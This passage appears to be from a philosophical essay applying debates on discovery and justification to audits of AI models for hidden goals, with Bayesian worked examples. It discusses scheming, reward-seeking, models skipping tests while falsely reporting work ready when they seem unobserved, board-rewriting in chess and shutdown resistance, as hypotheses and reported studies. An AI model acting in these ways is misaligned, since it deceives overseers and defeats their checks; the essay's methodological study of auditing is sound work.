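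Nyrup builds on this idea, which Peirce called the economy of research. Whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing depends on how much one can expect to learn and how much of one's limited resources the work would use. Probability matters, but an improbable hypothesis may be worth pursuing if the answer is very important or takes few resources to get.

Some philosophers have doubted that there are any standards for choosing which ideas to pursue. Paul Feyerabend argued that a declining line of research may always recover, so nobody can say when scientists ought to abandon it. Alan Musgrave replied with the example of a traveller choosing between two roads around a mountain, one usually clear and the other often blocked. An avalanche could close either road in the next five minutes, but the traveller still has reason to prefer the one that is usually clear. Similarly, almost any goal might turn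 out to be the one a model has, but an auditor can still have much better reason to spend a week testing some goals than others.

Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, express the balance as a formula:

*worth of pursuing H = expected epistemic value − expected practical cost*

Epistemic value is value for the purposes of knowledge. Pursuing H might end in accepting it, rejecting it, or remaining undecided. To find the expected value, a calculation taken from an earlier paper by Nyrup, one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability if one pursues H, and adds the results. One calculates the expected cost in the same way, because the outcomes may need different amounts of work. In the case of scheming, catching a model deceiving its developers might settle the matter in an afternoon, while a convincing negative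 result could take months.

On this account, scientists may have good reason to pursue an idea they believe is false if they can rule it out with little effort or learn a useful technique from it.

*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) lists several reasons for pursuing a hypothesis, including its interest, its plausibility, its fit with an ongoing research programme and how easy it is to test. The paper objects that a formula for expected epistemic value has no separate place for ease of testing or novelty, and it emphasises that the weight of each reason changes with the experimental situation. Including the resources a test requires in the formula partly answers the objection about ease. The objection about changing weights is more serious, and it is a reason to treat the numbers in any such calculation as a way to show the assumptions behind it.

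### A worked example

In an audit, much of the value of a test lies in the harm it might prevent. *Scientific Promise* would class this as non-epistemic value, but the calculation has the same structure. Suppose that a test never gives a false alarm, that finding a goal allows the developers to prevent all the harm it would have done, and that harm and cost are in the same units. Then

*value of a test = (probability of the goal × chance of detection × harm) − cost*

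The auditors of the coding model are considering two goals it might have. They think there is a 0.30 probability that it wants to pass tests even when its programs do not work, which would do harm of 10, and a 0.02 probability that it is a schemer, which would do harm of 1,000. Each test for a goal costs 1 and has a 50% chance of detecting that goal if the model has it.

| Goal | Probability | Harm | Calculation | Value of a test |
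|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests at any price | 0.30 | 10 | 0.30 × 0.5 × 10 − 1 | 0.5 |
| Scheming | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 | 9 |

Both tests are worth running, but the auditors should test for scheming first, even though they think the other goal is fifteen times as probable. Their search plan therefore lists the two goals in the reverse order of how likely they think each one is.

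The number of tests can mislead in the same way. Penn and Bauer argue that scientists change their support for a project over time, rather than allocating resources by a fixed judgement of its worth. The same happens in the example if the auditors can run several independent versions of the scheming test. By Bayes' rule, a first negative result lowers the probability of scheming from 2% to about 1%, and a second test is then worth about 4. A third is worth about 1.5 and a fourth about 0.3. The auditors should therefore run three tests for scheming before their first test for the more probable goal, as long as each result is negative.

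A change in cost can reverse the order without any change in what the auditors believe. If a convincing situation in which the model seems unobserved cost 12 to build, the first scheming test would be worth −2, and they should not run it. At a cost of 0.1, however, a test for scheming would be worth running even if the probability of scheming were only slightly above 1 in 5,000. Automated auditors may therefore justify tests for many far-fetched goals. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues, discussing AI tools in science, warn that speed and ease can also create "illusions of pursuitworthiness". A program can conduct a thousand conversations overnight, but somebody still has to interpret them.

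So far the example has given each goal its own test, but an auditor usually chooses among tests, and a single test may reveal more than one goal. In *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, Fischer (2025) argues that experiments need their own context of pursuit, which considers what one would learn, how likely the experiment is to succeed and whether it is feasible. *Pursuitworthy Experiments* (Fischer, 2026) adds virtues such as a clear signal, precision and simplicity. *Scientific Promise* includes breadth of sensitivity among these virtues, and the example shows why it might matter. A single test with a 45% chance of detecting either goal would be worth 0.45 × (0.30 × 10 + 0.02 × 1,000) − 1, or 9.35. That is slightly more than the dedicated test for scheming, despite the lower chance of detection.

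These calculations support Hanson's conclusion better than his own argument did. The harm a goal would do, the resources a test needs and the test's chance of success are reasons for or against testing, but none makes it more likely that the model has the goal. An auditor would be wrong to treat the harm scheming would do as evidence that the model is scheming.

Probability, by contrast, is relevant to both testing and belief. If the auditors had put the probability of scheming at 0.3%, the two tests would have been equally valuable, and below 0.2% the scheming test would not have been worth running. They need an estimate good enough to tell 2% from 0.2%, and before the audit much of their information about this probability may come from selection arguments.

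A selection argument can also help auditors without changing the probability that the model has the goal. They can use the argument about faulty tests to decide where to look for a desire to pass tests, namely on problems where a correct program fails. If this raised the chance of detection from 50% to 80%, the value of testing for that desire would rise from 0.5 to 1.4. Here the argument is only a reason to test, and the auditors lose nothing by strict separation. But if they also rely on it to put the probability at 0.30 rather than 0.02, they are treating it as a reason to believe that the model has the goal. They may still have grounds for leaving it out of the verdict, such as the need for agreement among people with different theories of training, but they can't justify doing so by saying that it was only a reason to test.

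## The case that reasons to test are prior probabilities

Wesley Salmon wrote his dissertation under Reichenbach, who was the strongest influence on his views (Hitchcock 2017, *Introductory Essay*). Salmon agreed with Hanson that scientists can have good reasons for suggesting a hypothesis before they test it, but he thought these reasons were evidence about whether the hypothesis is true and entered Bayes' rule as its prior probability. If he was right, auditors who use a selection argument to choose a test and then leave that argument out of the verdict are ignoring evidence.

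### Salmon's three stages

Salmon replied to Hanson in a 1967 book, *The Foundations of Scientific Inference*. According to Nyrup, Salmon found the standard answer, that discovery has no logic, "very disappointing". He distinguished three stages: thinking of a hypothesis, judging whether it is plausible, and testing it. In the second stage, a scientist decides whether the hypothesis deserves a test or can be dropped "without further ceremony". Salmon left the first stage to psychology but held that logic applies to the other two. He complained that Hanson sometimes confused the first stage with the second.

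In the coding model's case, the first stage is when an auditor first thinks of the possibility that the model wants to pass tests. The second is when the auditor notices that the faulty tests would have rewarded this goal. The third is the audit. Hanson's scheme would put the selection argument in the logic of discovery, while Salmon's puts it in the logic of justification, together with the test results.

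Salmon (1970) defended this arrangement in *Bayes's Theorem and the History of Science*. He remained committed to Reichenbach's distinction, calling himself an "unreconstructed reconstructionist", but denied that the two contexts exclude each other. An item belongs to the context of discovery if it is psychologically relevant to the hypothesis, and to the context of justification if it is logically relevant. Many items belong to both. Someone who adds up a column of figures finds the answer by the same steps that justify it. Discovery and justification are also nearly identical in a routine chemical analysis, though the technician's coffee break belongs only to discovery.

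This removes one argument for strictly separating the two contexts. A selection argument that prompted the search can also belong to the context of justification if it bears on whether the hypothesis is true.

### Why a successful prediction is not enough

Strict separation seems natural on a popular view of science that philosophers call the hypothetico-deductive method. Scientists deduce a prediction from a hypothesis, check it, and count the hypothesis as better supported if the prediction is true. On this view, a hypothesis's plausibility may help them decide whether to test it but has no further role.

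Salmon thought the picture "woefully inadequate", chiefly because a successful prediction supports too many hypotheses. Earman and Salmon illustrate this with Boyle's law, according to which the volume of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its pressure. A cubic foot of gas at one atmosphere shrinks to half a cubic foot at two, as the law predicts. But on a graph of volume against pressure, a straight line also passes through these two points. A third measurement, at three atmospheres, rules out the straight line, but infinitely many curves pass through all three points, and no finite number of measurements will leave only one. Scientists who prefer Boyle's law to all those curves must be relying on something besides successful predictions.

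Bayes' rule accounts for this further consideration through the prior probability. Salmon gives an example in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990). A factory has a new machine that makes 5,000 can openers a day, of which 1% are defective, and an old one that makes 1,000, of which 3% are defective. Someone picks a can opener at random from the day's output and finds that it is defective. A can opener from the old machine is three times as likely to be defective, but the new machine makes 50 defective ones a day and the old machine only 30, so the probability that this one came from the new machine is 5/8. An inspector who considered only the defect rates would blame the old machine and be wrong more often than right.

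A selection argument is meant to supply something like the production figures, because it concerns how often a kind of training produces models with a given goal. Auditors have nothing as good as a factory's records, but the example shows why information about that frequency would still matter after they saw the test results.

Salmon also warned in his 1970 paper that the hypothetico-deductive picture can make reasonable people look prejudiced. Most scientists ignored Immanuel Velikovsky's theories about the origin of Venus, which conflicted with basic laws of physics. A historian who counts only successful predictions as evidence may conclude that these scientists were closed-minded. But if prior probabilities also count, the historian can say they had good evidence against Velikovsky before anyone ran a test. Similarly, whether an auditor shows bias by citing the training in a verdict depends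 on whether the training is evidence about the goal.

### Salmon's answer to Kuhn

Salmon developed the argument in response to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, whose 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* challenged the distinction between discovery and justification. Salmon (1990) recalls in *The Appraisal of Theories* that the challenge shocked him so much that he put the book down unfinished. He later came to agree with Kuhn that scientists cannot choose between theories without judging how plausible they are. Kuhn seemed to infer that the distinction was misconceived, since plausibility looks like part of discovery. Salmon replied that it looks that way only to people who do not think of confirmation in terms of Bayes' rule. Plausibility is one of the terms in the rule, so it belongs "squarely within the context of justification".

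This reply preserves Reichenbach's distinction but does little to support a strict separatist. Salmon keeps the distinction by treating plausibility as part of justification, so a good selection argument also belongs to justification.

Salmon understood prior probabilities as rough estimates of how often similar hypotheses have succeeded. He suggested that James Watson and Francis Crick, delighted by the beauty of the double helix, were also drawing on experience that hypotheses that simple tend to be right. But simplicity doesn't make a hypothesis more likely in every field. Archaeologists would reject drought alone as the reason people abandoned a large settlement in fourteenth-century Arizona, because explanations that simple are usually oversimplifications in archaeology.

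The same caution applies to selection arguments that favour a goal because it is simple for a network to encode. On Salmon's account, a goal's simplicity makes it more probable only to the extent that experience with networks shows that simple goals are more common.

### Kordig's version without the numbers

Carl Kordig reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Discovery and Justification* (1978), he distinguishes the initial thought of a hypothesis from its plausibility and its acceptability. Thinking of a hypothesis doesn't require good reasons, but plausibility and acceptability do. Kordig sees no fundamental difference between the reasons relevant to each, except that a hypothesis needs more support to be acceptable than to be plausible.

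Kordig denies the difference in type on which Hanson's case depended. Nyrup points out that Kordig does not identify plausibility with prior probability. An auditor can therefore accept Kordig's argument and still doubt that anyone could put a number on the effects of training. If the faulty tests made it more believable that the model wants to pass tests, they still do so after the audit begins.

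However, some reasons to test a hypothesis, like the harm a schemer could do, are no reason to believe it. Nyrup describes another case, from the historian of physics Allan Franklin. In the late 1980s physicists tested the idea of a "fifth force", about 1% as strong as gravity and with a range of around a hundred metres. By the end of 1990 they considered it refuted, but some of them continued the experiments because the apparatus was already in place and further runs might improve their techniques or help to rule out similar hypotheses. *Plausibility and Experiment* (1993) argues that philosophers have often conflated plausibility with being worth pursuing, and the fifth force shows that an implausible hypothesis can still be worth testing.

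So Salmon's account does not cover every reason to test, only those that make the hypothesis more probable.

### One test result and two priors

Suppose an audit test detects reward-seeking in 80% of models that have this goal and gives a false alarm for 5% of models that do not. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16.

The auditors run the test on two coding models, and both test positive. The first learned from problems whose automatic tests were all sound, and the auditors beforehand put the probability that it seeks reward at 1%. The second differs only in having learned from problems with many faulty tests, and a selection argument leads the auditors to start at 20%.

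The same evidence gives different probabilities of reward-seeking in the two models because their priors differ. For the first model, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 16 gives 16 to 99, a probability of about 14%. For the second, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying by 16 gives 16 to 4, a probability of 80%.

Among 10,000 models of the first kind, 100 would seek reward. The test would detect 80 of them and give false alarms for 495 of the other 9,900, so auditors who declared every model that tested positive to be a reward-seeker would be wrong in 495 of 575 cases. Among 10,000 models of the second kind, 2,000 would seek reward. The test would detect 1,600 of them and give 400 false alarms, so the same policy would be wrong in 400 of 2,000 cases.

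A model that seeks reward is about 0.21 times (0.20/0.95) as likely to test negative as one that does not. A negative result lowers the probability of reward seeking from 1% to about 0.2% for the first model and from 20% to 5% for the second. After passing the test, the second model is still more likely to seek reward than the first was before testing.

The starting point matters less when the evidence is stronger. The auditors can add results from other tests by multiplying the likelihood ratios, provided that the results are independent of one another given whether the model seeks reward. If the combined ratio is 1,000, the odds rise to 1,000 to 99 (about 91%) for the first model and 1,000 to 4 (about 99.6%) for the second.

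| Audit evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One negative result | 0.21 | 0.2% | 5% |
| One positive result | 16 | 14% | 80% |
| Several results combined | 1,000 | 91% | 99.6% |

Under strict separation, the auditors would have to treat the two models alike after one positive result. They would still need a prior to state a probability. If they started from even odds to seem neutral, they would report 94% for both models. But starting from even odds means assuming that half of such models are reward-seeking, which is a poor estimate given the figures in the example.

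### Disagreement and weak foundations

A strict separatist can accept the arithmetic and object to its inputs. Suppose the 1% and the 20% come from two auditors who are assessing the same model but hold different theories of training. After one positive result, the first auditor concludes that the model probably does not seek reward, and the second concludes that it probably does. Salmon expected such disagreements, because he thought scientists could all apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach different conclusions if they started from different estimates.

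His main answer was that strong evidence eventually swamps the priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes results showing that, as evidence accumulates, the probability of a false hypothesis will very probably approach 0 and that of a true one 1. The last row of the table shows the effect. But Salmon pointed out that swamping depends on agreement about the likelihoods, and it also takes a lot of evidence. Five slight variations on one test may provide little more evidence than a single test, and an audit with two weeks to run may end with a ratio much closer to 16 than to 1,000.

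The separatist can also object that the numbers have no proper basis. In *Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, Kyburg notes that even the founders of classical statistics, who generally avoided prior probabilities, accepted Bayes' rule where its conditions hold, and he quotes R. A. Fisher: "When there really is exact knowledge a priori Bayes' method is available". The manager of the can-opener factory has such knowledge, but auditors don't, and Salmon's scientists rarely do. McLaughlin (1982) observes in *Invention and Appraisal* that there are no directly relevant frequencies before a hypothesis is first tested, so Salmon has to rely on considerations such as simplicity and symmetry. Glymour (1980) adds that, until very recently, scientists had hardly ever given explicitly probabilistic arguments for their theories.

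Salmon conceded much of this, admitting that reliable statistics on the success of hypotheses do not exist, but he said that very rough estimates would do. He also found it frightening that, if prior probabilities are just personal opinions, nothing prevents a scientist from giving a hypothesis a low one because of a hangover or a dislike of its author's politics. He demanded that investigators set such things aside and use all their relevant experience. As a further safeguard, the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested avoiding extreme priors for seriously proposed hypotheses and reserving a fairly high probability for the possibility that nobody has yet thought of the right one.

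These are good reasons for auditors to be modest about priors, but weaker reasons to exclude selection arguments altogether. If the argument about faulty tests is poor, the auditors should let it move their estimate only a little, say from 1% to 2%. If they can't tell whether 1% or 20% is nearer the truth, they can report that one positive result leaves the probability between 14% and 80%. That range is uncomfortable to report to a developer, but it describes what the auditors know better than any single figure would.

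### Reporting the likelihood ratio alone

The separatist's best reply is that the auditors don't need to choose a prior, because each reader can apply the likelihood ratio to their own. If the ratio is 16, a developer who starts with a 1% probability that the model seeks reward will arrive at 14%, and a regulator who starts at 20% will arrive at 80% from the same report. The auditors could also state the prior above which a reader should conclude that the model is more likely than not to seek reward. For a ratio of 16, this is 1/17, or about 6%.

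This is a useful way to report evidence, but it depends on theories of training more than it seems to. The false-alarm rate of 5% is an average over the models that do not seek reward. Suppose the test gives a false alarm for 17% of kludges and for 2% of models with the goal their developers intended. If one in five of the models that do not seek reward is a kludge, the average is 0.2 × 17% + 0.8 × 2%, or 5%. If another auditor believes that training produces kludges more often, say three in five, the average is 11%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 16 to about 7, although the two auditors agree about how every kind of model behaves.

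Salmon faced a worse version of this problem, because the alternatives to a scientific theory include all those that nobody has thought of yet, which he followed Shimony in calling the "catchall". Estimating how probable the evidence is if the catchall is true would require guessing the future history of science. He solved this by comparing named theories two at a time, which removes the catchall from the calculation. Auditors can do the same. The positive result is 40 times as probable for a reward-seeker as for a model with the intended goal, but less than 5 times as probable for a reward-seeker as for a kludge. These ratios do not depend on how common each kind of model is, so a report that keeps to strict separation should give them instead of the single ratio of 16.

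Comparing named hypotheses does not help if both predict the evidence equally well. The Copernican theory implied that the stars should appear to shift as the earth goes round the sun, but astronomers saw no such shift. Its defenders could make the theory fit the observations by adding that the stars were enormously far away, and the dispute moved to whether such distances were plausible. An auditor can similarly explain a negative result by supposing that the model is a schemer that recognises every test. Such a schemer would pass as reliably as a well-meaning model, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and reporting it does not help the reader. Salmon's formula then leaves only the priors. Any argument that training would, or would not, produce such a schemer is one of the few useful things the auditors could offer.

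Likelihood ratios alone usually leave open whether the hypothesis holds. For both coding models in the example, a positive result was 16 times as probable if the model seeks reward as if it does not, but only one of them probably sought reward. Hitchcock recounts a distinction Salmon drew in criticising Popper, between making predictions to test a theory and making them to guide practical decisions. Someone can test a theory without believing it, but a practical decision, such as a developer's decision whether to release a model, has to rest on some view of what is likely to happen.

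Very strong evidence is an exception. If the likelihood ratio is 1,000, anyone whose prior was above about 0.1% should think the model is more likely than not to seek reward. The auditors can then reach a verdict without settling on a specific prior. They still have to be confident that nobody has good reason to start lower, but that judgement is much easier to defend than a specific prior.

When the evidence is weaker, auditors who want to give a verdict can report the likelihood ratios first, then their prior and the arguments behind it, and finally the resulting probability. Readers who reject the selection argument can replace the 20% prior with their own and redo the multiplication.

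## Kuhn's case that theory enters both search and judgement

The likelihood ratios in an audit report help readers only if those readers can agree on what the auditors observed. Thomas Kuhn gave reasons to doubt that scientists can always agree on this. He argued that people need expectations to notice many of the facts they later cite as evidence, and that competent scientists can weigh the same evidence differently. If this is also true of auditors, their beliefs about what training selects could affect a report's verdict even if the report never mentions training.

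### Kuhn's doubts about the distinction

In the introduction to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn expects readers to complain that he has confused the context of discovery with the context of justification. He had grown up with such distinctions and still thought that, suitably recast, they had something important to teach. But he found them "extraordinarily problematic" when he tried to apply them to the actual situations in which scientists gain and accept knowledge.

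Philosophers had assumed they could draw the distinction neutrally, before studying any science. Kuhn thought it was already part of one theory of how science works, so using it to dismiss historical evidence against that theory was circular. He thought the distinction could still be right, but that philosophers had to test it against cases, as they would any other theory.

The usual reading, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, is that Kuhn rejected the distinction between discovery and justification. Aufrecht argues that he rejected some versions and kept others, and the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene also thinks Kuhn kept its core. On Aufrecht's reading, Kuhn accepted that a scientist's train of thought is distinct from the justification of the result, but denied that justification can do without values. This milder reading fits the *Introduction* better,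 and it suggests trying to separate the two strictly in actual audits before deciding whether that is workable.

### Noticing that something has gone wrong

Kuhn called the theories, methods and standard examples that a scientific community shares its *paradigm*. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, the sixth chapter of the book, he argues that the discovery of a new kind of thing begins with an *anomaly*, a result that violates what the paradigm led people to expect. Only someone who knows precisely what to expect will see that something is wrong. William Whewell had said something similar in 1840. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that a lucky accident is "only the spark which discharges a gun already loaded and pointed".

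Kuhn's main example is oxygen. In the early 1770s chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Joseph Priestley collected the gas from heated red oxide of mercury in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he decided it was common air with less phlogiston than usual. Antoine Lavoisier also took the gas for air at first, but by 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. Priestley never accepted this. Lavoisier had believed since 1772 that something was wrong with the phlogiston theory, and Kuhn thinks this helped him see what Priestley could not.

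The chemists' expectations also affected how they tested the gas. Both men used a standard test of the "goodness" of air, in which they shook two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measured what remained. Common air left one volume, and chemists expected from experience that any other gas would leave more. The new gas left about one volume, so both men identified it as air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley used four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. Chemists could not distinguish oxygen from air with the usual proportions, and they had no reason to change those proportions unless they suspected that such a gas existed.

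Hanson made a more radical claim in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), that observation is *theory-laden*, meaning that what people already know shapes what they see. He imagined Kepler and the astronomer Tycho Brahe watching the dawn together. Tycho, who believes that the sun circles the earth, sees the sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary sun. Hanson thought that in an important sense they do not see the same thing, even though the same light reaches their eyes.

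Kuhn cites Hanson in *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a later chapter of *Structure*, alongside experiments on perception. In the best known of these, Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed playing cards to people, including some impossible ones, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people almost always named an ordinary card without hesitation. With longer exposures they became uneasy, and most eventually saw what was wrong. Even at forty times the exposure needed for normal cards, more than a tenth of the impossible cards still went unidentified.

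Kuhn admitted that such experiments cannot directly show that trained scientists observe in this way. The card experiment is also somewhat reassuring, since most people eventually corrected themselves.

### Five values that guide a choice without dictating it

Scientists who agree about the observations may still disagree about which theory to accept. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, a lecture from 1973, named five characteristics of a good theory:

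- *Accuracy*: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- *Consistency*: it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related matters.
- *Scope*: its consequences extend well beyond what it was first meant to explain.
- *Simplicity*: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- *Fruitfulness*: it discloses new phenomena, or new relationships among known ones.

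Kuhn agreed with the philosophical tradition that accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness are vital when scientists choose between theories. He called these criteria values because they influence the choice without settling it. Each is imprecise, so people can reasonably differ about how to apply it, and the criteria often conflict with one another.

Copernicus's astronomy illustrates both difficulties. It was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the accepted explanations of falling stones and water pumps required a stationary earth. Simplicity favoured Copernicus in only one sense. He needed one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of its motion, while Ptolemy needed two, but calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system. Accuracy could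 be just as indecisive. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, so chemists had to decide which success mattered more.

An auditor may face the same kind of choice. Suppose the coding model exploits faulty tests in one programming language but rarely in others. The hypothesis that the model seeks reward is simple and has broad scope, but it does not explain the difference between languages. The hypothesis that the model is a kludge can explain the difference by adding a habit for that language, but it then becomes less simple. Two auditors could agree about every transcript and still prefer different hypotheses.

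The philosopher Samir Okasha reached a harsher conclusion than Kuhn's, using the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. As *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains, no rule that meets certain desirable conditions can combine the rankings from separate values into one overall ranking. Suppose accuracy ranks three hypotheses in the order A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Two values then favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so a majority vote produces no winner. The paper argues that the threat to rationality disappears if one takes seriously the subjective elements that Kuhn described.

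Those subjective elements alarmed Kuhn's critics. According to Aufrecht, Israel Scheffler accused Kuhn of letting faith and personal values into the context of justification, where they would make the choice of theories irrational. Harvey Siegel replied instead that Kuhn had described only how scientists decide, which leaves open whether they decide correctly. Aufrecht objects that Siegel assumes what he needs to prove, because values might be part of what makes a decision correct.

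*Scientific objectivity* (Berkovski, 2014) summarises Kuhn's reply to critics who invoked the distinction. Kuhn argued that textbooks mislead people by presenting crucial experiments as the reasons scientists accepted a theory. Those experiments usually came after most scientists had made up their minds. Foucault's pendulum, for instance, demonstrated the earth's rotation in 1851, long after astronomers had accepted it. The evidence scientists had while they were still choosing did not force a choice, and subjective factors remained.

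This is a good reply to anyone who thinks decisive tests settle most scientific disputes. It is less effective against Siegel, because scientists may have chosen before they had adequate grounds. The philosopher John Norton makes a related complaint in his seminar notes, *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011), that Kuhn never explains why his five values should lead anyone towards the truth. A cult could also have stable values and argue earnestly about how to apply them. Norton thinks this is easy to explain for consistency, since a theory that contradicts itself cannot be true, but much harder for simplicity. Salmon's treatment of plausibility as a prior probability was one attempt to fill this gap.

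### Discovery as an achievement

Kuhn thought it misleading to ask exactly when someone discovered oxygen, because discovering a new sort of thing means recognising both that it exists and what it is. In *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, Arabatzis (2006) builds a general argument on a similar idea. As Aufrecht explains it, Arabatzis treats "discovery" as a word for success. Nobody says chemists discovered phlogiston, because it doesn't exist. To count as having discovered the electron, physicists needed good reason to believe it existed. They also had to justify their results along the way, and each justified result helped them choose what to investigate next. Arabatzis therefore concludes that the contexts of discovery and justification are inextricably linked.

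Aufrecht is unconvinced, and reasonably so. Arabatzis has changed the meaning of "discovery", which in this debate usually refers to coming up with an idea. He also grants that one can still distinguish how someone first came up with a hypothesis from its final justification. An auditor who "discovers" that a model is a schemer has, in Arabatzis's sense, already justified the claim, but it does not follow that whatever made the auditor think of scheming helps to justify it.

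Friedrich Steinle's example, also in Aufrecht, is a bigger problem for strict separation. In the eighteenth century Charles Dufay varied his electrical experiments systematically and came to distinguish two kinds of electricity. He formed the concepts he needed to describe his results while obtaining them. Steinle argues that people can separate a claim's validity from its origin only while they take the underlying concepts for granted. When they question those concepts, they have to examine where they came from.

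A goal auditor may be more like Dufay than like a chemist doing a routine analysis. Researchers devised the categories "schemer" and "fitness-seeker" partly by thinking about what training might produce. It is still unclear whether these categories are good ones for describing a finished model, and an auditor who sorts transcripts into them has already assumed that they are.

### How an expectation gets into the audit evidence

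Suppose auditors expect the coding model to be a schemer, so they build a scenario in which monitoring appears to be off. In one run the model skips a slow set of tests, remarks that nobody will review the work, and reports that the program is ready. The auditors have told the grader to mark any attempt to exploit a lack of oversight, so the grader marks this run. If they had told the grader to mark careless work instead, the grader would probably still have marked the run, but it would have counted as evidence of a sloppy habit.

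White-box evidence has the same weakness. A component from a sparse autoencoder might respond to passages about secrecy, security cameras and surprise parties. If the auditors label it "deception", they can report that a deception component was active while the model skipped the tests. The same activity would be unremarkable under the label "being watched", because the scenario is about monitoring.

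A grader's expectation of scheming could make a mark much weaker evidence. Suppose a careful grader would mark 40% of a schemer's transcripts and 5% of other models' transcripts, so that a mark has a likelihood ratio of 8. A second grader, who expects scheming, marks every transcript the first would mark and half of the rest, whichever kind of model produced them. This grader marks 70% of the schemer's transcripts and 52.5% of the others, which gives a ratio of about 1.3. If the auditors start with a 5% probability of scheming and treat the second grader's mark as if it had a ratio of 8, they will arrive at 30%, when the correct figure is under 7%.

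If a selection argument led the grader to expect scheming, that argument has raised the reported probability without appearing in the report. Deleting every sentence about training would not remove its influence. Auditors who openly include the argument in their prior would count it twice, once in the prior and once through the grader.

### *Lessons from a Chimp*

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) think that biases of this kind have already affected published work on scheming. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, written at the UK AI Security Institute, they compare that work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were fond of their animals and hoped for a great discovery. They noted impressive feats, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance.

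Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of scheming research: much of the evidence is anecdotal, many studies lack hypotheses or adequate control conditions, it is unclear what would count as scheming, and researchers describe the results in language that attributes too much to the model. They say that not every criticism applies to every study, and that they want the risks to be taken seriously.

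One of Summerfield and colleagues' examples is a study in which language models played chess against a strong chess program. The researchers counted it as hacking when a model tried to rewrite the board, which the model o3 did in 74% of its games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that result. But the researchers also counted merely unexpected moves as hacking, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so a model that simply played badly could be counted as cheating.

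In another example, researchers told models both to complete a task at all costs and to let someone shut them down. When a model sometimes carried on with the task, the researchers reported that it resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as telling the model to recommend one dessert but also that another is better. If the model wavers just as much between desserts, its behaviour in the shutdown experiment may show only how it handles contradictory instructions.

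Summerfield and colleagues also respond to several likely objections. One is that scheming would be so dangerous that researchers should accept weak evidence of it. They answer that the importance of an outcome should not change how one assesses the evidence. Another is that models openly describe their schemes in their written reasoning. They consider this suggestive, but note that the reasoning may only partly reflect what determines the model's answer. They concede that AI systems, unlike chimpanzees, are improving quickly, so demanding every possible control could delay important findings.

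A further objection is that a model might be both scheming and following instructions, since its instructions could lead it to scheme. Summerfield and colleagues reply that if the behaviour is merely obedience, it is less worrying and "scheming" is the wrong word. This is fair when the researchers more or less asked for the behaviour. But "following instructions" is also an interpretation, and it needs testing as much as "scheming" does, because a scheming model would follow most instructions too.

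Some newer evidence is less open to the complaint about contrived stories. Claude Mythos 5's conduct in the UK cybersecurity exercise is harder to dismiss as role play because it had effects outside the exercise. Summerfield and colleagues also criticise researchers who saw that models could classify other conversations as tests and inferred that models know when they are being tested themselves. Anthropic's finding about Claude Mythos 5.2 is more direct because it concerns the model's own choices during its audit, though it still depends on how the AI reviewer interpreted the internal readings.

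### Whether anyone can measure a goal objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more basic doubt that better controls would not answer. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Under one definition they examine, a decision is directed towards a goal to the extent that one can predict it by assuming it is the best way to reach that goal. For example, a mouse in a maze is directed towards cheese if it reliably takes the turns that lead there.

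Rajcic and Søgaard's simplest objections, which they consider technical and probably fixable, concern mazes in which the mouse's choices make no difference. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, and a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that wanders at random. An auditor should still remember these cases, because a scenario cannot reveal a schemer that has nothing to gain in it.

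They take the problem of granularity more seriously. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Any goal described by a list of conditions can be turned into a different goal by adding another condition. The coding model's goal might be to pass tests, to pass tests that affect its reward, or to pass them with as little computation as possible, and its behaviour may fit all three.

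A third problem arises with two mice that each choose a path partly by guessing what the other will do. The definition assumes a single agent in an environment that does not respond strategically. With two agents, the calculation must include each one's guesses about the other's guesses, and it soon becomes too large to carry out. A model that treats its input as a possible test and adjusts its output to its prediction of what the auditors want is in much the same situation.

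Looking inside the network does not avoid these difficulties. In one method, researchers train a classifier on the activations of systems they already regard as more or less goal-directed, so the result depends on which systems they chose. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

One can accept much of this without giving up on goal audits. Auditors have to choose a definition and a level of detail, which Reichenbach would have called a decision rather than a discovery. Once they have chosen, however, they can't decide how well the description fits, because its predictions about new tests may fail. Auditors can often separate two finer descriptions by building a case in which the descriptions predict different actions, such as a faulty test that has no effect on reward. If no feasible case would separate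 them, a verdict should name only the broader goal.

### Results that contradict the expectation

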